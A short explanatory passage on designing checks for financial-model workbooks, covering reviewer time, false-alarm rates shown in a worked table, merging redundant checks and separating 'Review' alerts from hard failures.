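ICAEW's *Intro to Financial Modelling* advises modellers to add a check whenever they are in doubt. That suits the person building the workbook, but a reviewer has to read the results. At ten seconds each, eight checks take 80 seconds and sixty take ten minutes.

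An agent can run hundreds of checks and show only the rows that each give the reviewer different information. If two rows fail after exactly the same planted errors and draw on the same source, the agent can combine them. The total for the whole company should stay in the table because its reference figure comes from the reviewer. It may look redundant, since it fails only when a regional total does and passes if regional errors cancel.

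Extra checks also raise more false alarms. Suppose that 20% of deliverables are wrong, that the checks together catch 60% of those, and that each check has an independent 1% chance of failing for no good reason. If adding checks catches no new errors, the results are as follows:

| Number of checks | Correct deliverables with a false alarm | Failing deliverables that are really wrong |
|---|---|---|
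| 8 | 8% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 48% |
| 60 | 45% | 30% |

With sixty checks, most investigations find no error, and a reviewer may start to ignore failures. If the reviewer dismisses half of the 120 justified failures in every 1,000 deliverables, the number of wrong deliverables accepted rises from 80 to 140. Leaving false alarms aside, the share of accepted work that is wrong rises from 9.1% to 14.9%.

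Separating errors from alerts prevents some of this. Sales 25% higher than last quarter's may need an explanation, but they don't prove the workbook is wrong. If the master check treats that result as a failure, it will show a problem after every unusually good quarter. An agent can label such a result "Review" and use "Fail" only when a relation that must hold does not.

A check that often fails on correct work needs repair, and the inequality check in the town simulation is a good candidate. Taking the summary as soon as each run finishes, before another run can change the town, should remove the false warnings without widening the tolerance, which would make a new discrepancy easier to notice.
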